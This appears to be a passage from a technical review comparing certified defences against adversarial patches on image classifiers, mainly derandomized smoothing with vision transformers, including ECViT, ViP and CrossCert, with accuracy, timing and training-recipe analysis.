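A stride of 18 did about as well as the full set, and rounding again helps to explain why. For a 32-pixel patch and 75-pixel blocks, m + b − 1 is 106. Rounding this up to a multiple of the stride gives 108 for a stride of 18, and 112, 110 and 112 for strides of 7, 10 and 14. Salman and colleagues put the speedup at 18-fold, but a stride of 18 in both directions cuts the number of blocks by a factor of about 324. The result also depends on the starting positions. If the starts run from 0 to 216 in each direction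 and the blocks wrap, some patches can touch 7 × 7 = 49 blocks instead of 36.

The required lead does not explain why blocks certify fewer images. The table compares regions at s = 1 against a 32-pixel patch.

| Retained region | Share of image visible | Lead must exceed (share of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 19-pixel column | 8.5% | 44.6% |
| 25-pixel column | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| 37-pixel column | 16.5% | 60.7% |
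| 55-pixel block | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| 75-pixel block | 11.2% | 44.8% |
| 95-pixel block | 18.0% | 63.3% |
| 115-pixel block | 26.4% | 85.0% |

A 75-pixel block shows a third more of the image than a 19-pixel column, and the required lead is almost the same, so the base classifier must be producing fewer useful votes from blocks. Levine and Feizi had also found on MNIST that their network was substantially more accurate on strips than on blocks with slightly more pixels. A strip that crosses an object shows it from top to bottom, whereas a block often shows only a corner of it.

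Wrapping probably adds to the problem on ImageNet. Of the 50,176 positions for a 75-pixel block, only 22,500 (150 × 150) keep the block in one piece. The other 55% split it into two or four pieces at opposite edges of the image, which often show only background. With 19-pixel columns, only 8% of positions split the column. A certificate against a 32-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 22,472 votes, so even if every intact block votes for the correct class, the split blocks can easily prevent certification by voting for a rival.

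Leaving out the split blocks would not solve this. A patch near the centre would still touch 11,236 of the 22,500 intact blocks, so a prediction could be certified only if the vote were almost unanimous. Using 55-pixel blocks reduces the share of split positions to 42%, but each block then shows only 6% of the image.

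## The 2022 follow-up: training for narrow bands, and a conflicting comparison

In March 2022, five months after the smoothed ViT preprint, Chen and colleagues released a second transformer version of derandomized smoothing. Both papers appeared at CVPR that year, but Chen and colleagues do not cite the earlier one and present the use of a ViT as their own contribution. They kept Levine and Feizi's column ablations and certificate. Their model, ECViT (Efficient Certifiable ViT), has as many parameters as an ordinary ViT and differs only in how they trained it and how it computes attention.

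The largest version, ECViT-B, certified more ImageNet images than the smoothed ViTs of 2021. But in the same experiments, a convolutional network did better than an ordinary ViT-B of about the same size, which conflicts with the 2021 comparison.

### Training by reconstruction

A base classifier that trains only on labelled strips gets one piece of feedback per strip, the class. Chen and colleagues added a second task, in which the network also predicts the contents of hidden tiles around the strip. The idea comes from language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. Chen and colleagues argue that images are harder to complete than sentences because their parts vary more freely, so a network cannot learn to reconstruct a whole picture from a narrow strip in one step. They therefore approached the strip in three stages:

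1. The network receives 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It receives a band that covers 30% of the image and reconstructs a band of 60% centred on it.
3. It receives only a strip b pixels wide and reconstructs a band of 30% centred on it.

The reconstructed band always includes the visible strip. In the third stage, the band is about 67 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and the strip is 19, 25 or 37 pixels wide. After the three stages, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network with the attention scheme they use for the final vote. On ImageNet, each stage and the fine-tuning took 30 epochs, for a total of 120, the same number they used to train their ordinary ViTs.

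In every stage, the network classifies the image while it reconstructs. Let l be its class scores and Y the true class. For each tile i in the band to be reconstructed, let h_i be the network's output vector and z_i a target computed from the intact image. Collecting these into H and Z, the training minimises

CE(l, Y) + λ · CE(Z, H)

or

CE(l, Y) + λ · ‖Z − H‖₂.

CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1,000 to balance the two terms' effect on the weights.

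The first formula applies when the targets come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into codes and can rebuild the image from them. The classifier has to predict the code of each tile. The second formula applies to distillation, where the targets are the output vectors of a pretrained ViT and the penalty is the distance between them and the classifier's vectors. Neither helper network is used in the vote, so the certificate does not depend on them.

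Reconstruction requires an output vector for each hidden tile, so the network must keep the tokens of masked tiles during the three stages and can drop them only during fine-tuning. The paper's pseudo-code feeds the network the wider band instead of the narrow one. This is probably a mistake, because it would leave nothing to reconstruct.

### The contribution of each stage

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of ECViT-B that went straight to fine-tuning after one or two stages, with the same total number of epochs. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against 2% patches, both in percent, for VAE targets. The ordinary ViT-B in the first row had no reconstruction task.

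| Training | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 66.9 / 28.7 | 70.6 / 31.1 | 74.7 / 31.9 |
| One stage | 72.6 / 38.0 | 75.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 38.8 |
| Two stages | 73.3 / 39.7 | 75.5 / 40.5 | 78.4 / 40.7 |
| Three stages | 73.5 / 40.7 | 75.3 / 40.8 | 78.6 / 41.7 |

The first stage, in which the network still received more than half of each image, raised certified accuracy by 7 to 9 points. The second and third stages together added another 1.2 to 2.9 points. The gradual narrowing that gives the method its name therefore matters less than having a reconstruction stage at all.

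Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the first two rows differ in more than reconstruction. The ordinary ViT-B was trained on strips in every epoch and kept the tokens of black tiles, while ECViT dropped them in fine-tuning and in the vote. Chen and colleagues believe that the black tokens reduce accuracy, but they did not test an ordinary ViT-B without them, or the same sequence of visible areas without the reconstruction term. Salman and colleagues had found that dropping the tokens hardly changed accuracy, so reconstruction is the more likely source of the gain.

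The choice of target made little difference. After three stages, certified accuracy was 0.7 points higher with VAE targets than with distillation at a width of 19 pixels, 0.9 points higher at 37, and 0.1 points lower at 25. Chen and colleagues conclude that the VAE is better, which is true at two of the three widths.

On CIFAR-10 with four-pixel strips, going from one stage to three raised certified accuracy against 4 × 4 patches from 62.6% to 65.1% for ECViT-S and from 74.6% to 76.4% for ECViT-B. For ECViT-S, the whole gain came with the third stage. These figures come from 5,000 test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

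### Several strips in one pass

Chen and colleagues' second change is to how the vote is computed. Salman and colleagues treat each of the 224 ablations as a separate short input. ECViT instead processes several side-by-side strips in one pass and lets each token attend only to tokens in the same strip, a method Chen and colleagues call isolated band unit self-attention.

With b = 37, for example, strips that start at columns 0, 37, 74, 111, 148 and 185 fill almost the whole image, and a seventh starts at column 222 and wraps around the edge. The next pass moves every strip one column to the right, and 37 passes cover all 224 strips. In general, the method needs b passes instead of w.

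The restriction on attention keeps the certificate valid. If tokens from different strips could exchange information, a patch in one strip could change the votes of all the strips in the same pass, and m + b − 1 would no longer be an upper limit on the number of votes a patch can change.

Grouping does not reduce the computation any further than dropping tokens does, because the network still processes all 224 strips, each with its own tokens. With 16-pixel tiles, the b passes that make up the whole vote take roughly as much computation as b + 15 ordinary passes, or 52 instead of 37 at the widest setting. They would take only as much as b ordinary passes if every strip consisted of complete tiles, but a strip usually begins and ends in the middle of a tile, and both neighbours then need the tile at their common border. Grouping does let the processor start fewer separate computations, which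 matters mainly for small batches.

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they handle the tiles at the borders. They give the number of tokens per strip as hb/p², the same underestimate as in the 2021 paper. The handling of border tiles matters for the proof because, if a program encoded each one once, unmasked, and gave the token to both strips, a patch could change the vote of a strip that it does not touch. A safe program encodes each border tile twice, once with only the left strip's pixels and once with only the right strip's.

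Such an error would let a 32-pixel patch, which can overlap 48 pixels' width of tiles, influence 48 + 37 − 1 = 84 votes instead of 68. The required lead would rise from more than 136 votes to more than 168. ECViT-B's published result for 3% patches, 37.3%, already requires a lead of more than 150 votes, so its true certified accuracy against 2% patches would be below 37.3%. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate for each extra vote required, it would be about 32%. This error is hypothetical, since the paper describes selecting tokens from an image that has already been masked, which suggests that the implementation is the safe version.

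The published times do not resolve the question. For 1,024 images, one grouped pass of ECViT-B took 0.88 seconds at b = 19 and 1.09 seconds at b = 37, compared with 0.61 seconds for an ordinary pass. The extra time therefore grew as the strips got wider. Processing border tiles twice would explain why grouped passes take longer, but the extra time should then shrink with wider strips.

### Accuracy and time

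ECViT-B performed best with 37-pixel strips, reaching 78.58% clean accuracy and 41.70% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy was 47.4% against 1% patches. Against 10% patches, which are about 71 pixels wide, ECViT-B certified roughly 17% of the images.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. ECViT-B's certified accuracy was 9.8 points higher than that of Chen and colleagues' own ordinary ViT-B at the same width, but only 3.5 points higher than that of the 2021 ViT-B. The smaller ECViT-S had one to three points more clean accuracy than the 2021 ViT-S, depending on the strip width, but it certified fewer images. Its best certified accuracy was 30.1%, with 25-pixel strips, compared with 31.9% for Salman and colleagues' ordinary ViT-S.

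On CIFAR-10, ECViT-B had 93.5% clean accuracy and certified 76.4% of images against 4 × 4 patches, compared with 91.3% and 70.8% for the ordinary ViT-B. The new training helped the small model more on this dataset, raising certified accuracy by 13 points for ViT-S and by under 6 for ViT-B. On ImageNet, ViT-S had gained less than 2 points. On both datasets, the model with the large gain was one whose ordinary version had done much worse than its 2021 counterpart.

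The ordinary ViT-B, which processed every black tile, took 136.75 seconds to compute the vote over 1,024 images. ECViT-B took 40.5 seconds with the widest strips (b = 37) and 16.6 seconds with the narrowest (b = 19), making it 3.4 and 8.2 times as fast. Token dropping alone had made the 2021 ViT-B about 6.8 times as fast at b = 19, so the two methods save similar amounts of time, as expected from their equal computation.

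The absolute times in the two papers are not comparable. Chen and colleagues included image preprocessing and reported using V100 processors, while Salman and colleagues left out data loading and used an A100. Even so, Chen and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B took 0.61 seconds per pass, against 0.95 on the newer A100, so they probably used several processors or a lower numerical precision.

In Chen and colleagues' own measurements, the smoothed ResNet-50 took 69 seconds and the ordinary smoothed ViT-S took 87, so a transformer that keeps its black tokens had no speed advantage over a convolutional network of similar size.

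### A convolutional network ahead of ViT-B

For comparison, Chen and colleagues applied derandomized smoothing to four ordinary networks. Two of them, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, are the middle pair in the 2021 study. The larger pair is ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, and ResNeXt-101, with 89 million. ResNeXt is a residual network that splits the filters of each block into parallel groups (32 in this model). The table again gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy against 2% patches.

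| Base classifier | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.0 / 23.5 | 64.7 / 24.7 | 67.6 / 21.9 |
| ViT-S | 63.9 / 27.8 | 66.5 / 28.6 | 69.0 / 28.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 69.4 / 35.0 | 72.0 / 36.0 | 74.9 / 36.7 |
| ViT-B | 66.9 / 28.7 | 70.6 / 31.1 | 74.7 / 31.9 |

In the smaller pair, the transformer leads by 4 to 6 points of certified accuracy at every width, but in the larger pair the convolutional network leads by 5 to 6 points. In 2021, by contrast, ViT-B led by 10 points over a residual network almost one and a half times its size.

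At b = 37, ResNeXt-101 and ViT-B have almost the same clean accuracy (74.89% and 74.68%), but ResNeXt-101 has a higher certified accuracy, 36.69% compared with 31.88%. ResNeXt-101 reached the margin required for certification on 49% of the images it classified correctly, and ViT-B on 43%. In the 2021 results, the transformers had the larger margins, and ViT-B certified 52% of its correct answers at this width.

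The vote took 568 seconds with ResNeXt-101, four times as long as with the ordinary ViT-B and 14 times as long as with ECViT-B and 37-pixel strips.

The reversal did not extend to CIFAR-10, where ViT-B led ResNeXt-101 by 10 points against 4 × 4 patches, 70.8% to 60.7%.

### Two training recipes

The 2021 and 2022 studies share three networks, so comparing them shows the effect of the training recipe. With 19-pixel strips, ResNet-50 rose from 18.3% certified accuracy in the first study to 23.5% in the second, while ViT-S fell from 31.6% to 27.8% and ViT-B from 38.3% to 28.7%. Chen and colleagues' procedure therefore worked better for the convolutional network and worse for both transformers, especially the larger one. ViT-S's lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 13 percentage points to 4.

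The recipes for ImageNet differ in nearly every setting.

| | Salman and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001, constant | 0.00002, after five warm-up epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Batch size | 256 | 512 |
| Epochs | 30 | 120 |
| Starting weights of the transformers | DeiT | pretrained ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 |
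| Early stopping | for the ResNets | not mentioned |
| Black tiles' tokens in ordinary ViTs | dropped | kept |
| A strip's vote | for its top class | for every class that scores above 0.2 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight, while AdamW adapts the step size for each weight. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero to limit overfitting, but it has practically no effect at Chen and colleagues' setting.

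Salman and colleagues tested two of these settings separately. Early stopping improved their ResNets, and token dropping made little difference to their ViTs. Neither paper reports separate tests of the other settings. Longer training alone is an unlikely cause, because Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, used the 2021 recipe with a differently pretrained ViT-B and found that doubling the epochs from 30 to 60 raised certified accuracy against 2% patches by about one point. AdamW at this learning rate does not always ruin transformers either, because Chen and colleagues trained ECViT-B with the same optimiser settings.

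The starting weights are a more plausible explanation. DeiT's heavy augmentation includes methods that hide or replace parts of the training images, and a ViT trained without it may tolerate missing regions less well. Li and colleagues saw such a difference in a related task, where a classifier must give the same answer wherever the image is masked. A DeiT-B beat the original ViT-B by 3 points with the smallest masks and by 11 with the largest, which hid a third of the image, although the two were equally accurate on intact images. However, neither model was trained on masked images, and 120 epochs of training on strips could have removed much of the difference.

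The voting threshold changes the margins that certificates depend on. Suppose the base classifier scores the true class 0.35 and a rival 0.30 on one strip. Under the 2021 rule, only the top class gets a vote, so the true class's lead grows by one. With a threshold of 0.2, both classes get a vote and the lead stays the same. If the true class comes first with a score of 0.15, it gets a vote under the 2021 rule but not with the threshold. So the effect depends on how confident a network's scores are, which can differ between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-B even when they are equally accurate. But Levine and Feizi gained less than one point from a threshold on CIFAR-10, so it is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

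The strip width used in training may also affect the comparison. Salman and colleagues found that ResNet-50 certified 27% of images when trained on 37-pixel strips, and 19% when only tested on them. Chen and colleagues got 21.9% at that width, closer to the second figure, and do not state whether they retrained the ordinary networks for each width. If they did not, ResNet-50 could probably do better than their table shows.

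### Architecture or training

The ResNeXt-101 result refutes the general claim that a transformer certifies more images than a convolutional network of equal size. It does not show that convolutional networks generally certify more, because the ordinary ViT-B in that comparison scored far below what the same architecture can reach. The next table shows four training procedures for ViT-B, all with 19-pixel strips and 2% patches. Only the two results from Chen and colleagues use the voting threshold.

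| Training of ViT-B | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary | 66.9 | 28.7 |
| Salman and colleagues | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Li and colleagues, masked-autoencoder pretraining | 70.4 | 40.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, ECViT-B | 73.5 | 40.7 |

The 12-point range is larger than ViT-B's lead over WRN-101-2 in 2021 and about twice ResNeXt-101's lead over ViT-B in 2022. ResNeXt-101, with 35.0% at this width, falls between the weakest ViT-B and the other three. A comparison of two architectures under a single recipe can therefore favour either one, depending on which network the recipe suits.

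Poor training of ViT-B in particular explains the 2022 figures better than a general weakness of large transformers. With 19-pixel strips, the ordinary ViT-B certified 28.7% of images, barely more than the 27.8% for ViT-S, although it has four times as many parameters. In 2021, moving from ViT-S to ViT-B had added almost seven points. The reconstruction stages then raised ViT-B by 12 points and ViT-S by only one, which would be expected if these stages fixed a problem specific to ViT-B's training.

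The third row of the table independently supports pretraining on masked images. Li and colleagues started from a masked autoencoder, which He and colleagues had trained to reconstruct images from a quarter of their tiles, and otherwise followed the 2021 recipe. With 37-pixel strips, this raised clean accuracy from 73.2% to 75.8% and certified accuracy from 38.2% to 40.4%. This gain of about two points over a well-trained ViT-B probably better reflects how much reconstruction helps than the ten points that Chen and colleagues measured over their own baseline. Li and colleagues took their DeiT figures from the 2021 paper, so their work does not replicate its DeiT comparison.

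The best transformers are still ahead of the best convolutional network in these studies. At b = 37, ECViT-B's certified accuracy was five points higher than ResNeXt-101's. But ResNeXt-101 had no reconstruction stage, and Tian and colleagues later showed that convolutional networks can train on the same kind of task if they use sparse convolution. Nobody appears to have pretrained a large convolutional network this way and then smoothed it.

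The smaller pair provides firmer evidence, because ViT-S beat ResNet-50 in both studies and at every published width. With each network at its best width, ViT-S led by about six points in 2021 and four in 2022. The lead remained under two very different recipes, although both times the two networks started from differently pretrained weights.

Salman and colleagues had acknowledged a similar dispute in the published version of their paper. They note that ViTs at first seemed more robust than convolutional networks to natural and adversarial changes in general, but that later research questioned this. Their own claim concerned only masked images. The conflict over ResNeXt-101 has drawn little attention since. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), for instance, summarises both ECViT and the smoothed ViT without mentioning that their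 comparisons disagree. No published study seems to have trained ResNeXt-101 and ViT-B under both recipes, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

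## Accuracy and speed beside undefended models

A user who needs no guarantee can run an ordinary classifier, so a certified defence also competes with undefended networks. Salman and colleagues say that smoothed ViTs have clean accuracy "on par with regular (non-robust) models" and take two to five times as long to run as an ordinary ResNet. Their figures support both claims only when the comparison is with ResNet-50, and the best accuracy and the best speed come from different settings of the defence.

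### Clean accuracy

Smoothing with 37-pixel strips lowers ViT-B's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures from 81.8% to 73.2%, a loss of 8.6 percentage points that raises its error rate by almost half. With 19-pixel strips, the loss is 12.5 points. The smoothed ViT-B with 37-pixel strips is only 2.9 points less accurate than an undefended ResNet-50 (76.1%), because ViT-B is the more accurate network when neither is defended.

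The table compares each network with its smoothed version. All figures are percentages of ImageNet test images, and the losses are in percentage points. All smoothed networks were trained on 19-pixel strips.

| Network | Undefended | Smoothed, b = 19 | Loss | Smoothed, b = 37 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 50.6 | 19.1 | 54.3 | 15.5 |
| ViT-T | 72.0 | 52.3 | 19.8 | 55.6 | 16.4 |
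| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 24.7 | 57.8 | 18.3 |
| ViT-S | 79.7 | 63.5 | 16.2 | 67.1 | 12.6 |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 17.5 | 67.2 | 11.7 |
| ViT-B | 81.7 | 69.3 | 12.4 | 73.2 | 8.5 |

(Salman and colleagues give slightly different undefended accuracies elsewhere, 79.9% for ViT-S and 81.8% for ViT-B.)

The transformers lose less accuracy than their partners in the two larger pairs, but ViT-T loses slightly more than ResNet-18. Larger transformers lose less, but the smoothed ViT-B is still only about one percentage point more accurate than an undefended ViT-T, which has a seventeenth as many parameters.

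Judging by the main results, the corresponding CIFAR-10 comparison in the preprint lists three smoothed accuracies under the wrong networks, with ViT-S's under ResNet-18, ResNet-50's under ViT-S and ResNet-18's under ResNet-50. The undefended figures may be out of order too, so the losses for these three networks are unreliable. The smoothed figures for the other three match the main results. ViT-B loses 6.3 points, falling from 97.1% to 90.8%, while ViT-T loses 7.6 and WRN-101-2 loses 9.7. These losses are smaller than on ImageNet, but ViT-B still makes about three times as many errors as it does undefended.

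### Running time

The next table lists accuracy and the time taken to process 1,024 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is for 2% patches. The times for a stride of 10 are a tenth of the full times.

| Classifier | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds | Multiple of ResNet-50's time | Multiple of its own undefended time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1 | – | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
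| ViT-S, undefended | 79.9 | – | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ViT-B, undefended | 81.8 | – | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1 |
| ViT-S, b = 19, s = 10 | 62.2 | 30.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B, b = 19, s = 10 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B, b = 37, s = 10 | 72.6 | 36.1 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| ViT-B, b = 19, s = 1 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 | 47 | 33 |
| ViT-B, b = 37, s = 1 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 | 88 | 62 |

The "two to five times" in the claim refers to ViT-S and ViT-B with 19-pixel strips and a stride of 10. At these settings, clean accuracy is 14 points below ResNet-50's for ViT-S and 8 points below for ViT-B. The accuracy claim is based on a different result, 73.2%, from a configuration that takes 88 times as long as ResNet-50.

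ViT-B with 37-pixel strips and a stride of 10 is a fairer basis for the claim. It comes within 3.5 points of ResNet-50's accuracy but takes about nine times as long to run. Compared with the undefended ViT-B, it is 9.2 points less accurate and takes six times as long. The doubt about strips that wrap around the edge also applies to the certified accuracies at this stride.

Whether a sixfold slowdown matters depends on the use. At 5.9 seconds for 1,024 images, an A100 still processes about 170 images per second in large batches. A small processor in a camera or a vehicle has much less capacity to spare.

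### Undefended models in 2026

Undefended networks have improved since 2021. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) updated the internal components of the plain vision transformer while keeping its overall structure. Their ViT-B-sized model, ViT-5-B, has 87 million parameters and reaches 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, 2.4 points above the ViT-B of the 2021 comparison. DeiT-III-B, an earlier transformer of this size, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters, both score 83.8%. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on the standard ImageNet training set.

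The smoothed ViT-B of 2021 is now 11 points less accurate than the best of these models. ECViT-B, at 78.58%, is 5.6 points behind that model but 2.5 points ahead of the undefended ResNet-50. Derandomized smoothing had therefore caught up by 2022 with the model that Salman and colleagues chose for comparison, though an undefended transformer of the same size is still clearly more accurate.

The accuracy gap to the largest models is wider. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet for a network trained on two large image collections, with only a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet on its frozen features. The paper calls this the best result for this kind of test, and fully trained classifiers may score higher. ECViT-B scores almost 11 points lower, and the 2021 ViT-B scores 16 points lower. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the networks and their training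 data, so it overstates how much smoothing lowers accuracy.

Extra computation can also make an undefended network more accurate. ViT-5-B needs about 3.1 times as much computation at 384 × 384 pixels as at 224 × 224, and its accuracy rises to 85.4%. The smoothed ViT-B with 19-pixel strips and a stride of 10 takes 3.3 times as long as its undefended form and reaches 68.3%. A similar increase in computing can therefore provide either slightly higher accuracy or a guarantee with lower accuracy.

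A newer transformer could also serve as the base classifier. ViT-5 adds four tokens, called registers, that start with the same learned values for every image, so they would not carry information from outside a strip into its vote. The certificate would still hold, but higher accuracy on whole images does not guarantee an equal gain on strips.

### Patch attacks on undefended networks

The undefended networks' advantage in clean accuracy disappears under attack. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. For each picture, the attack

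1. tries every position where the patch covers exactly one tile, and every position where it covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring tiles, which makes 365 positions in all;
2. optimises the patch's content for 20 steps at each position, to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the true one;
3. keeps the most promising fifth of the positions of each type and optimises the content there for another 480 steps.

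DeiT-S classified none of the attacked images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 1.2% correctly. XCiT-S, a transformer-like network that also has convolutional layers, classified 4.1% correctly. The patches were half as wide as the 2% patches against which the smoothed ViT-B certifies 38.3% of images.

Earlier attacks had made some undefended networks look safer. Croce and Hein cite a study that measured 6.25% accuracy for DeiT-S and 24% for ResNet-50, on different pictures. Another study found that DeiT-B, the starting point of the smoothed ViT-B, kept 13.1% accuracy against a patch fixed in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced that figure to 0% with their own optimisation, without moving the patch.

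Researchers have disagreed about whether transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. In one test in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), imperceptible changes to the pixels in a 32-pixel square fooled DeiT-S on 38.7% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 20.9%. The paper attributes the transformer's weakness to its attention being misled into focusing on the adversarial patch. The same flexible attention helps a transformer concentrate on a visible strip.

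A patch made for one position may fail at another. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that early patches against ViTs had to line up exactly with a tile, and that a shift of one pixel greatly reduced their success. But an attacker can still succeed by optimising the patch for its new position. Croce and Hein's patches also reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 0% when they straddled four tiles.

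Croce and Hein dispute that transformers are always weaker, since XCiT-S withstood the attack better than ResNet-50. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes the broader literature on adversarial robustness as conflicting. For undefended networks under a strong patch attack, the difference between architectures matters little in practice, because accuracies of 0% and 1.2% are both too low to be useful.

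Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, offers some protection without a vote. Croce and Hein also tested a DeiT-S trained against small changes to every pixel. Its accuracy was 66.4% on clean images and 21.4% under their patch attack. The smoothed ViT-S with 37-pixel strips has almost the same clean accuracy, 67.1%, and certifies 35.3% of images against larger patches, 23 pixels wide. However, it takes about 50 times as long as the adversarially trained network, which needs only one ordinary pass. Training specifically against patches might narrow the difference in robustness.

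The loss of clean accuracy is justified only if attacks are common enough or harmful enough. Suppose an attacker puts a 2% patch on a share q of all pictures and always fools the undefended ViT-B, which then classifies 81.8(1 − q)% of pictures correctly. The smoothed ViT-B with 37-pixel strips classifies at least 73.2(1 − q) + 38.2q% correctly. These two figures are equal when q is about 18%. If an error on an attacked picture is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the smoothed network becomes preferable when q is about 2%.

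### What the certificate guarantees in use

With 19-pixel strips and 2% patches, the ViT-B classifier is right and certified on 38.3% of ImageNet pictures, right but uncertified on 31.0%, and wrong on 30.7%. Some of the wrong answers may also be certified, since the certification test only checks how far the winning class leads. Salman and colleagues do not report how many are. For example, if the network classifies most strips of a wolf picture as a husky, the label "husky" can be certified, which means that a patch cannot change it.

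A deployed classifier may receive a picture that already contains a patch. If its answer for that picture is certified, no change within one patch-sized area can alter the answer. Restoring the original pixels under the attacker's patch is one such change, so the classifier would have given the same answer for the unattacked picture.

An attacker can, however, make the certification test fail without changing the answer. With 19-pixel strips and 2% patches, certification requires a lead of more than 100 of the 224 votes, and a patch can reduce the lead by up to 100. A picture with a lead of 120 votes is therefore certified, but an attack can cut its lead to 20, leaving the answer unchanged but uncertified. The original picture needs a lead of more than 4Δ, or 200 votes, to be sure of passing the test after an attack. A system that rejects all uncertified answers would therefore let an attacker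 block many more pictures than the certified accuracy suggests.

Two patches of the stated size require a lead of more than 200 votes, because each can touch 50 strips. Splitting a patch into smaller ones also helps the attacker. Together, two 16-pixel patches have half the area of one 32-pixel patch, but they can touch 68 strips, so the lead must exceed 136 votes instead of 100.

The size limit is measured in image pixels. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 20 metres is about 64 pixels wide from 10 metres, so a certificate for 32-pixel patches no longer covers it. The user therefore has to set the limit for the closest view that matters, and fewer images can be certified at that larger size.

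The certificate also does not cover changes to the whole image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports tests of undefended networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ResNet-50 kept 60.85% accuracy with a patch alone, but 12.49% when the picture also contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The 60.85% is far above Croce and Hein's 1.2%, probably because the patches were much weaker. If the noise is present before the attacker adds a patch, a smoothed ViT can still issue a valid certificate for the noisy picture. But noise may reduce the number of votes for the correct class, so the certified accuracy measured on clean photographs may not hold for noisy ones.

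### Evidence in one small region

Salman and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing can reduce clean accuracy on pictures whose class is apparent only from a small region. An undefended network does not have this limitation because it processes the whole picture at once.

For example, an object 20 pixels wide appears at least partly in 38 of the 224 strips when the strips are 19 pixels wide. The other 186 show only the surroundings. Even if all 38 strips vote correctly, the classifier gives a wrong answer when more than 38 of the others, about a fifth, vote for the same wrong class. With 37-pixel strips, the object appears in 56 strips, and more than a third of the remaining 168 would have to vote for the same wrong class to outvote them. This may be one reason wider strips improve clean accuracy.

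No defence can avoid losing some certified accuracy on such pictures. If a patch can cover the whole object, the attacker can replace the object with one of another class, and the rest of the picture may contain no sign of the original. This does not explain the loss of clean accuracy, which occurs on unaltered pictures.

Salman and colleagues do not measure how much of the loss comes from small objects. The 8.6-point loss is an average over ImageNet, and it could be much larger in tasks such as recognising distant road signs or finding small defects in manufactured parts.

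## Later certified defences built on voting transformers

The guarantee described so far is certified recovery, which means that the classifier's answer stays correct under attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the system will raise an alert if a patch changes the answer. Li and colleagues designed ViP (2022) to offer both, using a ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder. This pretraining suits both tasks because each requires the network to classify incomplete images.

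### Recovery and detection in ViP

ViP's recovery method is the column-voting transformer already compared with the 2021 and 2022 models. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 70.8% clean and 41.4% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches, probably from its 60-epoch run. Li and colleagues called their ViP result a new state of the art, although ECViT-B had reached slightly higher certified accuracy a few months earlier, using wider strips.

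For detection, ViP shows the classifier nearly the whole picture. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. For example, 36 masks are enough for a 224-pixel image with 64-pixel masks and 32-pixel patches. The classifier labels the unmasked picture and every masked copy, and ViP raises an alert if any of the labels differ.

The proof assumes that the classifier gives the clean picture and all its masked copies the same class, c. If a patch changes the unmasked picture's class to d, the mask that covers the patch still produces the same copy as before, which the classifier labels c. Since c and d differ, the alarm goes off. Li and colleagues also extended detection to two patches at once, which nobody had studied before.

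Detection certifies far more pictures than recovery because each copy hides so little of the picture. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) put the gap between ViP's clean and certified accuracy in detection at 9.1 points for 2% patches. In recovery, the gap is 29 points. The paper also reports that the best earlier detection methods left about one ImageNet picture in four uncertified. A detection certificate doesn't stop an attacker from setting off the alarm, and the system then has no reliable answer.

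*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) had already used the same test with an ordinary pretrained ViT. It hid a region by preventing the other tokens from attending to that region's tiles, so it needed no extra training. It certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, and kept the undefended network's clean accuracy of 81.8%.

### Cross-checking two defences

CrossCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, combines two recovery defences, a voting transformer and a masking defence of the PatchCleanser type (described below). It warns the user if the two defences give different answers.

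The simplest case is a picture that both defences classify correctly when it is clean. If both also certify it, both still give the right answer under any patch, so an attacker can't change the answer or set off the alarm. If only one certifies it, that one still gives the right answer, and the other either agrees or causes an alarm, so a wrong answer is never returned without an alarm.

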